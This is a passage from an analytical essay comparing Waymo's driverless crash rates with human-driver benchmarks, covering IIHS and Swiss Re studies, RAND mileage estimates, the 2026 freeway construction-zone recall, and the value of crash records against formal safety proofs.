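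| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo publishes the differences as numbers and percentages, and the counts in the table follow from those.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counts 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49.

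Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin, a rate about 4% higher than that of human drivers. So few crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

### How to build a human benchmark

Until June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required companies to report any physical contact between a driverless car and something else. Crash figures for human drivers come mostly from police reports, which omit many minor crashes. Comparing the two directly would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

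Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes it reports would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. It does not adjust the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

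Teoh and colleagues lowered the driverless figure instead. They read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the high cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, including doubtful cases. Had they kept all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The two rates would be equal only if they had wrongly rejected 139 crashes, or 45% of those they left out. That many errors seems unlikely, because across all companies only 16% of the reports they judged too minor mentioned police involvement, compared with 68% of those they clearly accepted.

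Both studies leave out freeways, because Waymo had driven few or no driverless miles there. Waymo weights the human crash rate by how much its cars drive in each part of a city, whereas IIHS uses the average for the whole urban area, so its San Francisco figure includes Oakland. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from location. Waymo's injury crash rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS figure.

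Comparisons with human drivers can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts its own cars, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. In 2022, the national rates were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles.

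### Is it a fair comparison?

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* to comparing a new car full of safety equipment with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This comparison removes most of the difference in vehicle age but still includes drunk drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober drivers travel, so a benchmark for them is hard to calculate. Teoh and colleagues say their benchmark shows how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive.

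Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since nobody inside can be hurt. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty. Of the rest, 45% caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. If that share had applied to all 64, Waymo would have had about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and its rate would still have been about 66% below the human rate.

Other critics point out that much of the analysis comes from Waymo. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answered that we don't know. In reply, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quoted a journalist who agreed that outside analysis would be more credible but noted that the data were public and nobody else had analyzed them. IIHS has since done some outside analysis, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions.

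Comparing Waymo with a different group of human drivers can even reverse the result. In a report that Changing Lanes disputes, Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of deaths and serious injuries was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. According to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, they compared three crashes in 220 million Waymo miles with 16 in 1.75 billion for-hire miles. The confidence intervals overlapped, and they said the two rates could be comparable. For all injury crashes, which provide far more data, they found 0.71 per million miles for Waymo and 2.15 for the for-hire fleet.

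Waymo's table has the same count of three serious crashes, a 95% reduction from the 58 expected at its benchmark rate. That rate is 0.21 per million miles, about 23 times the rate for New York's for-hire drivers. Slower streets in New York may explain part of this gap, but I don't expect them to explain all of it. The two sources may also define serious injuries differently. Chance alone could explain Waymo's count only if the benchmark were more than seven times too high.

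### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

In the 2010s, the research organisation RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match the human record on deaths. It started from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the 3/n rule from the robot trials, showing a rate no higher than this with 95% confidence takes 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million, miles without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test drives alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

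Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly that distance, 271.3 million miles, but there have been deaths. City Journal reports that two of the three serious crashes were fatal, though nobody in a Waymo died. In the first, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light and was not at fault. Excluding such crashes would bias the comparison, because the human figures also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

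Each fatal crash raises the distance required. After two fatal crashes, the distance must be long enough that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer only 5% of the time, which means it would be expected to have 6.3. The table gives the distance for two human rates. The higher rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, comes from the IIHS data for surface streets in Waymo's cities and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

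| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, human rate 1.09 | Miles needed, human rate 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 769 million |

If there have been no more fatal crashes since March, Waymo has driven less than half the distance required by the national rate but is only 5% short of the distance required by the local rate. The local rate is the better match because, like Waymo's figures, it counts vehicles and leaves out freeways. But one more fatal crash would raise the required distance from 286 to 352 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths, and Koopman says the same of every company.

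Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% reduction in deaths, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Waymo (2026) reported a total of about 220 million miles to the end of March, roughly 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace, 5 billion miles would take more than 20 years, though fleets can grow. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles, based on the 50,000 rides a week it gave at the time, but by May 2026 it was giving 500,000 a week.

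Koopman's estimate also assumed that software updates never introduce a defect. Waymo's totals combine all its software versions. Suppose a new version has driven 20 million miles, about five weeks' travel for the current fleet, without a fatal crash. Its fatality rate could still be as high as 15 per 100 million miles, 14 times the national human rate. A rise in injury crashes could be detected sooner. At Waymo's usual rate, the new version would have about 13 injury crashes in that distance, so 27 would be a noticeable increase.

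### Closed freeways

Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways on 19 May 2026, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Federal records showed 13 incidents in which its cars had driven into closed construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) dates five of the Phoenix incidents to 19 April. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars might enter construction zones because the software fails to recognise them or puts too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

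None of this could appear in Waymo's benchmark comparison, because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes. Even if Waymo had included the 13 incidents and all of them had caused injuries, its reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

A failure rate per construction zone can also mislead, because most of the zones may have been on ordinary streets rather than freeways. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports Waymo's statement that its cars pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. At that rate, they passed through about 390,000 between the first incident on 11 April and the suspension, and failed at about one in 30,000. But if they had met only 26 closed freeway sections, for example, they would have failed at half of them. Five of the failures happened on one day, which suggests a common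 cause rather than chance.

An average crash rate is not enough to judge safety because it can hide concentrations of risk, which Koopman calls risk hot spots. He imagines driverless cars cutting US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but with every victim a child on a school crossing.

Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it leaves out crashes that a Waymo causes without being touched. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The article mentions no contact with the Waymo. Police data also omit untouched human-driven vehicles, so the rule is consistent, but a car that causes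 crashes by stopping in the wrong place can still look safer than it is.

Waymo began updating its software on 16 June (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). The problem continued, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (Slashdot, 2026) attributes the order to repeated incidents involving construction zones. In one case, a driverless Waymo tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). Waymo then stopped all freeway service, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving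 cars*, 2026).

### Crash records and proofs compared

Waymo decides whether a new version is ready before that version has a crash record. It uses a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, supported by test results and acceptance criteria. Waymo (2023) also describes collision avoidance tests on a closed track. In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Neither Waymo nor IIHS presents the crash record as a test of Lipschitz bounds or convex safe sets, so the record is not evidence for or against those methods.

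| | Worst-case proof | Crash record |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every state and disturbance that the model allows | Whatever the fleet has met, including things nobody modelled |
| What it misses | Anything outside the model or the specification | Very rare failures, new places, and danger that has not yet caused a crash |
| Effect of a software update | The engineer must check that the proof still applies, and may have to repeat it | Old miles count only if the new version is at least as safe |

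The IIHS data give a rough idea of how many crashes a following-distance proof could prevent. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, two were two-vehicle crashes in which the Waymo hit the back of the other vehicle, and 13 were crashes in which another vehicle hit the back of the Waymo. A proof that a car never hits the one ahead covers the two but not the 13. A broader guarantee, such as the RSS rule that a car must never cause an accident, would cover more, but Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was or might have been the main contributor in only 10 of the 64. Most of the other crashes depend on what other drivers do, and for those a crash record is more informative than a proof because it includes drivers' mistakes at the rate they actually make them.

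The two counts also don't show that a proof would have little value. Waymo's cars may run into others so rarely because they already keep a safe distance, and two crashes are little evidence of how they would respond if the car ahead braked as hard as it could. A proof covers that case even if it has never happened to the fleet.

A proof about distances to detected obstacles would not have kept the cars off the closed freeways, because they did not recognise the closures. An engineer could add a rule that the car must not enter a closed road, but the proof would then have to assume that the car detects every closure, and the incidents showed that it does not. After its cars drove into flooded roads in April 2026, Waymo restricted where and when they could operate while it worked on a permanent fix. Such a restriction can also keep a car within the conditions that a proof assumes.

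A proof about a particular network no longer applies once a software update changes the network's weights, but repeating it can be quick. The cruise control proof, for example, took less than ten minutes. If a projection or gauge map guarantees safety, engineers can replace the network without repeating the proof, provided that the filter, the vehicle and the assumptions about sensors stay the same. An update to the perception software may invalidate the assumptions about sensors. Engineers then need new evidence about detection errors, which has to come from tests or from the road.
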